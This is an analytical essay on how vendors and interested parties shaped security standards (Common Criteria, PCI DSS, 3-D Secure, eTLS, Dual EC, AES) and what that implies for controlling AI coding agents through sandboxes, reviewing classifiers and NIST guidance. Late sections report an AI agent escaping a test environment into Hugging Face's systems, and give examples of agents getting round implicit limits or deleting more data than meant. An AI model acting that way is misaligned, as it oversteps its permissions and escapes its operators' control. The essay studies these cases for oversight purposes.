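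Price is an especially poor measure of risk for agents. One developer's subscription to a coding agent could cost too little to trigger a purchasing review at many companies, yet the agent might have access to a live database. A company that wants to control this risk should base its review on what the agent can access, for example by requiring approval before any agent gets credentials for a live system, whatever the subscription costs.

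Cities that did ask questions often couldn't use the answers. One employee asked vendors for a standard statistical measure of their models' performance, but nobody in the department knew what value would be acceptable. Each vendor tested its product on its own data, so staff couldn't compare products. Many vendors also refused to give basic information, calling it intellectual property. A few were open, including a maker of autonomous drones that explained where its system was inaccurate. The city then changed its rules to keep the drones out of those places.

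Knowledge helped only when the person who had it could also refuse the purchase. Rebecca, an IT director, turned a product down after the vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary. She did so because city policy required a review, and that answer was unacceptable under the policy. Reviewers elsewhere raised similar objections but couldn't stop the purchase. A security engineer who can only advise a company's product team is in the same position as those reviewers, even when the advice is good.

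Cities had the least power over products they already used. Vendors added AI features under existing contracts, and some refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but others depended too heavily on the software to leave. Claude Code's new default also reached subscribers through a product they already had. Unlike the vendors that refused opt-outs, Anthropic lets users switch back to manual approval. But the change came without a new purchase, which is when most organisations would have reviewed it.

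The city staff also had to sign contracts before they could try many of the systems. One contract limited a city to five phone calls for support. Software companies are in a stronger position because they can try a coding agent for a month, test it in a disposable environment and then stop using it. That advantage shrinks as they build their work around one provider's settings and tools.

English councils reported similar problems. *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on a workshop and interviews with 29 experts from 19 organisations, including suppliers. Procurement staff felt pressure to innovate and save money, and had very little time or ability to question what suppliers told them. They also had no clear way to get redress if a product didn't work as promised. The government's guidance gave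 them little help. The institute's earlier review of 16 guidance documents and laws had found more than 50 terms for ideas related to social benefit.

The pressure to keep up with competitors surely affects companies that buy coding agents too. Lack of technical knowledge affects them less, at least when their own engineers choose the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners have also published guidance on agents that is far more specific than what these councils had.

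### What vendors write on the form

US cities have tried to make vendors all answer the same questions in writing. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, publishes a form with 23 questions about how an AI product works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. More than 300 public bodies have used the form. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who fill them in or read them.

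Vendors explained clearly what their products were for, but 21 of the 39 forms contained no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a performance measure but gave no number. Other vendors gave a figure without saying what they had tested, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so outsiders could not repeat them or compare products. When asked about performance, one vendor stated how much time its customers saved on writing reports.

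The interviews suggest why. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, which vendors treated as a chance to advertise. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Vendors also worried that frank answers would help competitors or create legal trouble. The coalition mostly checked that forms were complete, not that they were accurate. Some public employees wanted only an explanation of how the product would solve their problem, not technical detail.

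Vendors sometimes disclosed more in private conversation than on the public form. One agency employee said a vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. This suggests that buyers should treat the form as the start of a discussion and then ask for the test data. It also suggests that making disclosure public can make it less frank, since a vendor may tell one customer about a weakness it wouldn't reveal to everyone.

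Buyers with few experts may have to rely on what a vendor tells them. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early warning systems for students, notes that many public agencies see buying from a vendor as their only option because they lack technical staff. The vendors can then use trade secrecy to withhold their systems' training data and logic from the agencies. The contract also limits what anyone can later change to make the system fairer.

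Anthropic and OpenAI disclose much more than most of these vendors, since both have published figures for how often their reviewing models fail. But both companies chose most of the cases on which they were judged, and a customer comparing their figures has the same difficulty as Jennifer's department.

Independent tests already provide part of the remedy. Yang and colleagues ran three companies' reviewing models on tasks that Ji and colleagues had written, and none of the vendors chose the questions. Those tasks cover only one weakness, ambiguous requests, and vendors can train for a test once it is public. A large customer could write a few dozen new cases based on its own systems, including some that a sandbox or a simple rule should stop without any model, and ask each vendor to run them.

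## Security standards shaped by interested firms

Buyers who can't write their own test cases often ask for a certificate instead. They then depend on whoever wrote the standard and whoever ran the test. Vendors have helped write many security standards, and several are old enough for outsiders to have checked the results.

### The PIN pad and the paperclip

From 1985 to 2000, the US National Security Agency (NSA) used criteria known as the Orange Book to test computers that the government planned to use for secret work. Taxpayers funded the tests, and the testers worked for the organisation that would suffer from a weak product, so they had little reason to go easy on it. But according to Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), an evaluation could take two or three years, and the approved products were always obsolete.

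European governments wanted their defence contractors to compete with American suppliers, and set up a scheme in which the vendor arranged the evaluation. In the mid-1990s, the United States and its allies replaced their national schemes with a shared standard, the Common Criteria, which kept the European arrangement at all but the highest levels. An evaluation has four steps:

1. A company, trade group or government writes a protection profile, a list of security requirements for a type of product, such as smartcards.
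2. The vendor applies the profile to its own product in a document that defines what the laboratory will test.
3. The vendor chooses a licensed commercial laboratory and pays it to do the tests.
4. A government body reads the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

Vendors can influence every step before the last. Anderson writes that they design profiles around what they can do easily, for example by having a device's start-up code tested but leaving out most of its operating system. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains that vendors also prefer laboratories that ask fewer questions or finish sooner. Governments can revoke a laboratory's licence, but the researchers knew of no case where one had. Laboratories with high standards complained that they lost business.

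One product of this system was the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers type their PINs. The protection profile for such terminals required them to resist tapping devices. Murdoch and colleagues found that a criminal could cut a small hole in the i3300's case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. A compartment at the back had room to hide the tapping device. The researchers asked for the evaluation report, which should have been public, but were refused it. A licensed laboratory had tested the terminal, but no government body had certified it. The British banks' trade association ran its own version of the scheme without government certification, and called the terminals "Common Criteria evaluated".

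A rigorous test can also cover too little. IBM's 4758, a device in which banks keep their encryption keys, passed the highest level of FIPS 140, a US standard under which vendors also choose the testing laboratory. The device had tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors, but the evaluation left out the banking software that decided who could export a key. In 2001, Bond found that this software would build a long key out of two short ones. Without physically tampering with the device, an attacker could have it generate two short keys, crack both in about two days, join them, and use the result to export and read the bank's own keys.

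Vendors sometimes want stricter rules if the rules will hurt a rival. Anderson describes how smartcard makers pressed laboratories to require all makers of cryptographic products to develop them on computers cut off from the internet. Smartcard makers already worked that way, but their competitors relied on GitHub and other online services. The rule would raise the competitors' costs, and Anderson thinks this was its purpose.

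The evidence about the two broken devices is strong, because the researchers published attacks that others could repeat. The evidence that letting vendors choose their laboratory weakened products in general is less direct. It comes mostly from people who worked in or around the system, and nobody seems to have compared break-ins on certified and uncertified products. The US Government Accountability Office found that the scheme's American managers had no metrics or evidence to show that it improved security, according to FCW's *GAO: Common Criteria is not common enough* (2006). The director of product certification at Symantec, a vendor, told GCN (2007), "We're just going through the motions." Britain withdrew from the scheme in 2019 after helping to run it for two decades.

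The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled this kind of shopping around. In their model, a seller picks a certifier, which examines the product and may demand changes before customers decide whether to buy. As Anderson summarises the result, sellers usually seek the endorsement that requires the least improvement. Competition between certifiers raises standards only in special cases, such as when the certifier cares more about users than the seller does. A voluntary certificate can even be a bad sign. Ben Edelman found that websites with a TRUSTe trust seal were more likely than others to try to install malicious software, because well-known brands didn't bother to apply for one.

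### Merchants under the card brands' rules

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) explains that Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB formed a council to write security rules for businesses that handle card payments. The main set of rules is called PCI DSS. The card brands had good reason to want secure shops, since people who fear fraud use their cards less. They also cared about who would pay for the fraud that remained. Anderson writes that such standards shift liability and protect the bank more than the merchant. If card numbers are stolen from a shop that has broken one of the rules, the shop is in a weak position to argue that the bank should bear the loss.

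Online shops have to pass a scan by an approved company of their choice. In 2007, Jeremiah Grossman, who founded one such company, told eWEEK's *Security Experts* that the system seemed "set up not to find vulnerabilities". Some of his customers wanted to argue about how serious a flaw was because they needed to pass, and his company sent them to a competitor it expected to pass them. Grossman sold a more thorough service, so he had an interest in calling his rivals lax.

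Rahaman and colleagues, who had no scanning service to sell, later tested the claim. None of the six PCI scanners they tried fully followed the council's guidelines, and the scanners issued certificates to merchants that still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers also wrote a lightweight scanner, ran it on 1,203 shopping websites, and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from compliance.

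This is the best measurement in any of these cases, but it measures enforcement rather than the quality of the rules. A shop with one violation may still be much safer than it would have been without PCI DSS, and a violation isn't a break-in. The card brands also handled security updates better than the governments behind the Common Criteria. Anderson notes that PCI was the only one of these standards that could cope with products that are updated regularly.

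The card brands had mixed interests and produced mixed results. They wrote requirements that could reduce fraud, but left compliance checks to companies that compete for the shops' business. If a shop's security fails after it passes a scan, the brands lose little by finding that it never complied.

### A password box with 250 million users

Fraud in online card payments grew quickly after British banks put chips on their cards, because the chips made fraud in shops harder. By 2008, fraud on payments made without the card present cost £328 million a year in the UK, more than half of all card fraud losses. Visa and MasterCard promoted a protocol called 3-D Secure as the solution. When a customer paid online, the shop's page showed a box from the customer's bank, where the customer had to enter the correct password to complete the payment.

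*Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode*, a 2010 paper by Murdoch and Anderson, called the design a textbook example of what to avoid. The password box had no address bar, so customers couldn't check who was asking for their password. When one of the authors first saw it, he looked up the web address behind it and phoned his bank, which wrongly told him the site was fraudulent. It belonged to the bank's own contractor. Many banks let customers set the password in the middle of a purchase, sometimes after asking only for a date of birth, and criminals soon copied the form. One bank asked for the PIN that customers used at cash machines.

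Verified by Visa, Visa's version of 3-D Secure, had 250 million users. Better-engineered ways to log in existed, such as OpenID and Microsoft's InfoCard, but few companies would rely on them because nobody had agreed to pay if they failed. Shops that adopted 3-D Secure became less liable for disputed payments. The customer's bank took on that liability and could pass it to the customer in its terms. The Royal Bank of Scotland's terms made customers "financially responsible for all uses" of its version. A British bank couldn't have made customers liable for forged paper signatures in this way, because the law treats a forged signature as void.

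Some of the design choices seem less careless when customers bear the losses. Some banks asked for selected letters of the password instead of all of it. This defeats simple keystroke-recording programs, but it also leads customers to write the password down, which breaches the bank's terms and lets the bank refuse a refund. Murdoch and Anderson suggest that this may have made the practice a rational choice for the bank.

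They document the weaknesses well, with examples of real fraudulent sites. They infer why the protocol spread from contracts and from Visa's marketing, which advertised a "global liability shift". The inference is convincing because shops had an obvious financial reason to adopt the protocol whether or not it worked, but the paper includes no survey of shops or comparison of fraud with and without the protocol. Murdoch also worked part-time for Cronto, whose product the paper names as a possible stopgap. He disclosed this, and others made the same criticism of the protocol. Krebs (2011), in *Loopholes in Verified by Visa & SecureCode*, wrote that such programs add little real security or "merely shift the risk to another party".

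Murdoch and Anderson wanted regulators to let banks transfer liability for fraud only once customers had a device that showed them the amount and the recipient and let them approve that exact payment. The banks would then have had to build a better system before they could stop paying for fraud.

### Banks that wanted to read their own traffic

In 2016, buyers wanted to weaken TLS, the standard for encrypting traffic between a browser and a website. Older versions let a company keep one long-term private key for a server, give copies to its monitoring equipment, and decrypt recorded traffic later. A thief who stole the key could also decrypt years of recorded traffic.

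TLS 1.3, then nearly finished, removed this option. In the new version, the two computers each generate a fresh secret number for every connection and discard it afterwards, so a stolen long-term key can't be used to decrypt recordings of earlier connections. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy.

On 22 September 2016, Andrew Kennedy of BITS, which represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies, asked the working group writing TLS 1.3 to delay it. Kennedy wrote that nearly all of those companies had "significant, security-critical investments" in equipment that decrypted their internal traffic. They used this equipment to detect intruders and fraud and to trace faults. The law also required them to keep readable records of what brokers wrote. Monitoring each computer separately would be harder to manage, and a supervised employee could tamper with the monitoring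 software.

The banks stood to save money, but they also had a real security problem. The working group belonged to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which debates its standards on open mailing lists. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson replied no, because "We're trying to build a more secure internet." He added that the old method had been removed from the text about a dozen drafts earlier. Another cryptographer, Hugo Krawczyk, pointed out in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016) that a server could reuse the same secret number for every connection, though he wondered whether he should be "putting these surveillance-friendly ideas in people's minds".

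According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the IETF decided against standardising the idea after a long discussion, and BITS then took it to ETSI, a European standards organisation with more than 850 members. In October 2018 ETSI published "Enterprise TLS", or eTLS, which it announced as "created by industry, for industry" (ETSI, 2018). eTLS used a fixed secret number.

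An ordinary browser can connect to an eTLS server without modification. The specification required a notice in the server's certificate, where anyone who checked could see that eTLS was in use. But *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* (Popov, 2018) quotes a clause that let operators omit the notice "in some essential circumstances". Two IETF security directors objected that the fixed number violated the assumptions behind TLS 1.3 and that the name would mislead people (IETF, 2018). ETSI renamed the protocol ETS.

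This design is weaker because one stolen key opens every session encrypted with that key, as the specification acknowledges. The design's effect on security in practice is much less clear. EFF feared that public websites would use it, by accident or on purpose, but gave no figures on adoption. The danger is real, though. *NULL Encryption and Key Exchange Without Forward Secrecy are Discouraged* (Preuß Mattsson, 2023) refers to reports of mass surveillance through stolen keys that forward secrecy would have made useless for reading old traffic.

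The banks' problem also persisted. In September 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, published a guide to monitoring TLS 1.3 traffic inside a company's own data centre. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025), who wrote it, include employees of JP Morgan Chase, US Bank and several makers of monitoring equipment, so interested firms were again involved. An earlier draft from NIST (2023) describes one option, in which the server keeps the same key for a limited time. This resembles eTLS, but someone who steals the key can read only the traffic from that period. The guide is also voluntary and doesn't create a look-alike protocol. Preuß Mattsson (2024), in *NIST*, still objected, arguing that companies should do any such monitoring on the computers at either end of the connection.

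### The government's random numbers

Dual_EC_DRBG is a notorious corrupted standard in computer security, but the interested party was a government, not a firm. It generates the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys, using two fixed public values, P and Q. Whoever chose P and Q could have kept a secret number that links them, and anyone with that number can predict all later outputs after seeing one.

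The NSA supplied Dual EC, though the published NIST standard listed only NIST employees as its authors. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstruct how it got through three standards organisations. At ISO, the international organisation, 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved a draft without Dual EC. The United States rejected the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC, which ISO adopted in 2005. At NIST, John Kelsey, one of the two listed authors, asked the NSA's mathematicians to check his draft because he had reached "the limit of my competence". In 2004 he asked where the constant Q came from. A colleague from industry answered that the NSA had blocked a safer way of choosing it and had forbidden him to discuss the matter publicly.

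In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed that the output wasn't properly random, and two Dutch researchers improved on his attack in May. NIST published the standard in June without fixing the flaw. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers announced that P and Q could hide a back door. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number, and it kept the method in the standard.

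By then, experts had no reason to choose Dual EC, which was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Yet it was the default in BSAFE, a widely used toolkit from the security company RSA, so programmers who used the toolkit without thinking about random numbers got Dual EC. *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made the NSA's method the default. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year.

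Two people familiar with the contract told Menn about the payment. RSA denied having made a secret contract to include a generator it knew was flawed. In the statement Schneier quotes in *NSA Spying*, RSA says it chose the default in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role". RSA could have taken the money and still trusted the NSA. Several former employees told Menn that officials had misled RSA. Princeton CITP points out that the default stayed in place until NIST advised against the method in September 2013, six years after the Microsoft researchers' warning.

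It has not been proved that the NSA kept the secret number. Bernstein and colleagues consider the documents strong evidence of a deliberate attack, while Project Bullrun, the website that collects the research, leaves the question open. Sources also disagree about how much the method mattered. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) describes it as not widely used, whereas Bernstein and colleagues found it in dozens of commercial software libraries, though its presence in a library doesn't show that it was used.

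The case provides little evidence about commercial bias. The NSA apparently wanted a product that would fail, but an AI provider gains nothing when an attacker takes over its customers' agents. The case is still relevant to AI because it shows how powerful a default is, and how weak a standards body is when it can't check its adviser's work. In July 2014, NIST reported that a panel reviewing the affair had concluded that NIST may ask the NSA for advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it".

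### Fifteen ciphers in public

NIST had already run a much better process by then. In the 1990s it needed to replace DES, the US government's standard cipher, whose keys had become too short. NIST's reputation was poor because the government had been promoting SKIPJACK, a secret cipher, in a chip that let officials recover the keys. Smid (2021) recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that NIST concluded it couldn't win acceptance for another cipher that the government had designed and judged alone, so it held a contest.

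Anyone in the world could enter NIST's competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). According to *Status Report on the First Round*, NIST required each cipher to be public and free of royalties, and accepted 15 candidates in August 1998. It invited everyone, including rival entrants, to attack them. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) lists the five finalists, including one from IBM and one from RSA's research laboratory. The winner was Rijndael, by two Belgian cryptographers.

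Winning the contest would have brought a company prestige and perhaps customers, even without royalties. But because IBM wanted its own cipher to win, it had an equally strong interest in finding flaws in the other 14, and every other entrant was in the same position. Commercial rivalry had already helped to expose the weakness of DES. RSA's laboratory sponsored a public challenge in 1997, and volunteers with thousands of computers found a DES key in 96 days. The next year, a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours.

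A DES key has 56 bits and the shortest AES key has 128, so an attacker guessing keys has 2⁷² times as many to try. A machine that needed 56 hours for DES would need about 30 billion billion years for AES at the same speed. This comparison covers only key guessing, and the AES contest existed largely to look for cleverer attacks.

Smid led the project, so his account of its success isn't neutral. The contest also doesn't prove that closed design always fails. SKIPJACK was considered a strong cipher for its key length when the government published it in 1998. But in 1994 an outsider, Matt Blaze of AT&T, had found a flaw in the system for recovering keys. Five experts chosen by the government had examined SKIPJACK in private and vouched for it, but few critics changed their minds.

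TLS 1.3 went through a similar process. Companies that make browsers, servers and network equipment all worked on it, and the banks had to argue for their request in front of opponents. Those opponents could see what the banks wanted and why, explain what everyone else would lose, and suggest alternatives. The resulting standard protected users better than the version the banks had asked for. However, the open process couldn't stop BITS from going to another organisation, as Lerner and Tirole's model would predict.

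In both of these successes, anyone could read the design, firms with conflicting interests took part, and outsiders could test the claims. These conditions were mostly missing elsewhere. 3-D Secure, for example, reached hundreds of millions of accounts with almost no academic scrutiny, and banks in disputes with customers often withheld the certification reports they relied on.

Dual EC complicates this, because NIST published the method and outsiders broke it. The criticism had no effect because the people who had to act on it depended on the NSA's judgment. By contrast, in the AES contest NIST could drop any candidate and still have 14 others. Public testing seems to work only when someone is able to understand a bad result and free to act on it. Johnson and colleagues found the same among US city employees who review AI products.

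### Baselines, tests, losses and defaults

Interested parties used four methods again and again in these cases, and each has a possible counterpart in the control of AI agents.

The interested firms chose the baseline for comparison. ETSI argued that eTLS kept companies from falling back on older, less secure protocols, while EFF compared it with TLS 1.3 and called it a step backwards. Both comparisons were accurate. A classifier similarly looks good when compared with a tired person who approves everything, and its provider can publish that result in good faith without comparing it with a sandbox, as Anthropic's tester study did. A standard that required agent controls to be "at least as safe as human approval" would make this baseline permanent. Nearly any control could meet that standard if the people in the comparison were as inattentive as those testers.

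The vendors' main advantage under the Common Criteria was that they could decide what the laboratory examined, so they didn't need a dishonest laboratory. The IBM 4758's certificate, for example, was accurate about the hardware. A certificate that a reviewing model resists prompt injection could be just as accurate without covering vague requests, on which Ji and colleagues found auto mode far weaker. Anthropic also chose and paid Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex. Murdoch and colleagues criticise this kind of arrangement, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

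Shifting losses onto others can weaken the buyer's incentive to seek good security, as well as the seller's incentive to provide it. Anderson imagines a bank that buys a certified product. When a fraudster robs a customer and she asks for her money back, the bank replies that it followed the industry's standard and so wasn't negligent. The product is useful to the bank largely as a defence in court, so the seller needs to make it only good enough to pass certification. Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a client's records, and the company can show that an approved model reviewed the action. If courts accept this as reasonable care, the client bears the loss, and the company has little reason to pay for a sandbox as well. A certified policy engine, which is a deterministic control, would give the company the same defence even if it contained a useless rule.

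Standards can work better when insurers shape them. US insurance companies set up a testing laboratory in 1894 because electric light bulbs were causing fires and the insurers paid for much of the damage. This gave them roughly the right incentives, although the laboratory also came to depend on testing fees. An insurer that covered damage by agents would similarly want to know whether a reviewing model adds anything to a sandbox, regardless of which it had to recommend.

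Defaults affect people who take no part in debates about standards. Experts had reached a clear verdict on Dual EC by the end of 2007, but it didn't reach programmers who had never chosen a random number generator. A default for agents can likewise stay in use after the evidence stops supporting it. The difference is that Anthropic announced its new default publicly and gave its reasons, and any user can change it. Anthropic can also correct a mistake for nearly all users with one update, which RSA could not do for products its customers had already shipped.

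### Where agents are different

These cases are famous because something went wrong or unusually well, so they can't show how often interested firms weaken a standard. They also aren't fully independent. Anderson wrote or co-wrote the main accounts of both the Common Criteria and 3-D Secure, and both accounts use his economic argument about who bears the losses when security fails. Rahaman and colleagues' scans, the Government Accountability Office's findings and Britain's withdrawal separately support parts of the story.

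Most of the cases also concern standards that somebody could impose. A shop that wants to accept cards has to follow the card brands' rules, and a company that sells to a government may need a certificate. No comparable standard requires anyone to let a model approve an agent's actions, though several organisations have started to write rules for agents.

In some of these disputes, people already knew of a better design. TLS 1.3 was nearly finished when the banks asked for something weaker, and Murdoch and Anderson could describe a safer way to approve payments. A reviewing model is a similarly weak substitute when it replaces a refund limit or a sandbox, but not when it decides what "clean up my branches" covers, because no stronger fixed rule exists for that decision.

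Reviewing models are also harder to standardise than ciphers. AES is the same algorithm today as in 2001, so an analysis of it stays valid until somebody finds a better attack. A provider can replace its classifier or rewrite the instructions at any time, and earlier test results then apply to a version no longer in use. The Common Criteria already failed to keep up with monthly security patches. An AES-style contest for reviewing models would have to run continuously, with rivals and academics supplying new attacks for each round. OpenAI's engineers would probably look harder for flaws in Anthropic's classifier than any laboratory that Anthropic pays, and Anthropic's engineers would probably do the same with OpenAI's.

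Fixed rules are easier to certify, which is an advantage but can also encourage superficial checks. An auditor can quickly confirm that a company has a deterministic policy engine, but finding out whether its rules restrict anything takes much longer. They may not, as the users who allowed every Python command showed. Companies that sell policy engines would benefit from a standard that required only having one. They could also press for requirements that only large customers can meet, such as a central gateway for every tool call, much as the smartcard makers did with their disconnected computers.

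## Who is writing the security standards for AI agents

NIST is working on security guidance for AI agents but had not finished a standard for them by early December 2026. Its publications so far recommend several fixed limits and leave open whether a model, instead of a person, may approve an action.

To find out whether the companies that take part in this work changed the rules, we have to compare what NIST had already planned, what the companies asked for and what NIST then published.

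### More than 80 comments

In January, NIST (2026) asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents, warning that hijacked agents might endanger public safety. In February, it launched a programme to develop technical standards for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). More than 80 substantive comments arrived in March. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarise them in *Securing AI Agent Systems* for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

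Deterministic enforcement was among the most common requests. The AI search company Perplexity wanted at least one deterministic layer outside the model, as did Elastic and CrowdStrike, software companies that sell security products and so might benefit from such a rule. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a university research centre with no such product, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited attacks that got past models' defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

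Wallsten and Oh Lam list the Frontier Model Forum among the supporters of a deterministic layer. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In its letter, the forum supported fixed controls but wrote that security "will require combining deterministic controls with dynamic, reasoning-based defenses" (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), because traditional methods weren't designed for the risks of the model itself or of the software that runs it as an agent. Codex's combination of a sandbox and a reviewing model would fit this description. The forum didn't address whether the model may make exceptions to the fixed control, as Auto-review does.

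The five companies also sent their own comments. Amazon and Microsoft wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of writing a new one, and Amazon treated deterministic controls outside the agent as the starting point. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. Part of OpenAI's response covered how to constrain the environment in which an agent runs. Microsoft and Anthropic argued that the official definition of a security incident doesn't fit cases where an agent causes harm using access it was given.

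### Anthropic's comment, two weeks before auto mode

Anthropic (2026) made a strong case for fixed limits in its comment of 9 March. It divided an agent into the model, its tools, the software that runs it and the environment around it, and wrote, "Hard boundaries at the execution layer catch whatever got through everything else." It also warned that security designs that depend on a model behaving perfectly will eventually fail.

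Elsewhere in the comment, Anthropic preferred the model's judgment. It wrote that Claude's requests for clarification can work better than blanket approval prompts because they are triggered by "the model's own assessment of the situation rather than by a fixed ...". For irreversible actions, it suggested that a classifier, the model's training or a label on the tool could trigger a pause, but said that none of these was fully reliable alone.

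Anthropic also told NIST that an agent in a tightly closed environment can act more freely, while a more open environment "leans harder on per-action approval". The comment described approval prompts as an important backstop but warned that people stop reading them. Fifteen days later, Anthropic released auto mode, which hands most of those approvals to a classifier and doesn't require a sandbox. Anthropic wrote that no single setting of the boundary is right for everyone, and that what matters is choosing it deliberately. But Anthropic made that choice for anyone who got auto mode by default in August, with the sandbox off.

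Anthropic's main request to NIST was for "facilitation over prescription", meaning that government should provide measurements, shared definitions and incident information rather than mandate designs. It didn't ask NIST to accept a model as a substitute for a sandbox. It thought standards suited the model layer better than the product layer, where controls depend on how each product works. If NIST did write product-level standards, Anthropic wanted it to have a clear theory of their benefit and the resources to keep up.

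This advice has a good justification, because a rule written in 2025 might well have required a person to approve every command, making permanent a control that most users had stopped taking seriously. But whether to turn a sandbox on by default is also a product decision, so the advice would leave Anthropic free to make the decisions that matter most here. A standard could avoid this problem by specifying a result instead of a design. For example, it could require that no agent be able to delete live data permanently within 48 hours, and let each company decide how to achieve that.

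Anthropic's comment gives two different accounts of commercial incentives. In one passage, Anthropic writes that "market incentives are broadly aligned with improved security outcomes", because large companies demand security before they buy. In another, about the tools that agents connect to, it writes that the incentive structure "rewards shipping fast and connecting broadly". The first account may be true of banks and the second of small toolmakers. But coding agents have both kinds of customer, and the second account is close to Anderson's explanation of why software platforms neglected security.

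### Requests and results

In October, NIST published ten groups of voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called these practices the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the sandboxes used to test AI models. The agencies call AI "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order of 29 September required it.

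NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. They recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs and limiting its network connections, with a strict list of approved addresses "where possible". They also recommend telling the agent clearly what it may do and preparing a control policy with "infrastructure for automated enforcement".

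Automated enforcement could mean code or a model. None of the ten technical controls in the guidance specifies whether a model may approve an exception to the network list, so Auto-review seems compatible with the guidance. Auto mode without a sandbox fits less well, because a classifier then decides many network requests that a list could have handled. A user who chose that setup wouldn't be breaking any rule, though, because the practices are voluntary and written mostly for AI laboratories.

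Several of the March requests resemble what NIST has published or plans to publish, but the dates rule out some of the apparent influence.

| Request in March | What NIST has published or planned | Did the comments cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance without mandates (Anthropic, trade associations) | Voluntary practices | Probably not: the Frontier Model Forum's letter already thanked NIST for developing voluntary guidelines |
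| Extend existing frameworks (Amazon, Microsoft) | Planned but not yet published: agent rules based on NIST's main catalogue of security controls | No: NIST had proposed this in August 2025 |
| A deterministic layer outside the model (Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike) | Minimal access, and a network list where possible | Unclear: both were standard security advice long before agents |
| A term for harm by an agent that nobody has attacked (Anthropic, Microsoft) | A definition of a "control incident" | Possibly |

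The last row is the most likely case of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic had complained that NIST's documents covered attackers and people who misuse AI but not an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and still does harm. The agencies now define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies or controls. They exclude actions caused by prompt injection, and they contrast the new term with the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident that Anthropic had criticised.

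The match isn't complete. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. This would probably count as a control incident if the consequences were significant, because the agent got round an implicit limit. In another, a user tells an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes both groups. It is disputed whether anybody "instructed" that deletion. The definition therefore leaves open the question of consent, on which auto mode's classifier made most of its mistakes.

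Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that Anthropic's comment caused the change. Microsoft had made the same complaint, and in July OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, which gave the agencies a strong reason to define such incidents. The definition also doesn't obviously favour providers, because it treats the AI system as the source of the incident, and a company is unlikely to want its product described that way.

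### The agent rules come last

NIST's more important text for ordinary companies will probably be a set of "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. Under the plan in NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), the volume on agents comes last, and the whole series is due to be finished in 2027. The first two volumes were due in draft by the end of June 2026. In late October, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only a January outline of the volume on predictive AI. Meanwhile, providers have changed their defaults several times.

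On 9 November, NIST released a draft catalogue of attacks and defences, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). Two of its five authors work for NIST, and the others work for Northeastern University, the UK's AI Security Institute and ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voice models. None works for the five large companies. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and is meant to inform other standards. It is accepting comments until 18 December. The catalogue's vocabulary may shape later rules that require particular defences, though the catalogue itself doesn't require any.

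NIST is also working on how agents prove their identity and get permission to use a company's systems. In a blog post, NIST writes that agents should be treated as "first-class entities" with their own credentials. Okta, which sells identity software, asked for "first-class digital identities" in its comment. The similar wording doesn't show who borrowed from whom, and NIST was interested in the subject before the March comments. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked companies about their support for the Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting agents to tools that Anthropic invented. A company can influence a standard without lobbying, by releasing technology that others adopt before the standard is written.

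Wallsten and Oh Lam discuss whether such standards could favour particular firms. They note that voluntary standards often become compulsory in practice, because courts use them to judge negligence, and governments and insurers write them into contracts. For now they see little risk that one company will control the standards, since the comments came from firms that sell very different things. The cloud company Cloudflare, Okta and the web-domain company GoDaddy proposed competing approaches to agent identity.

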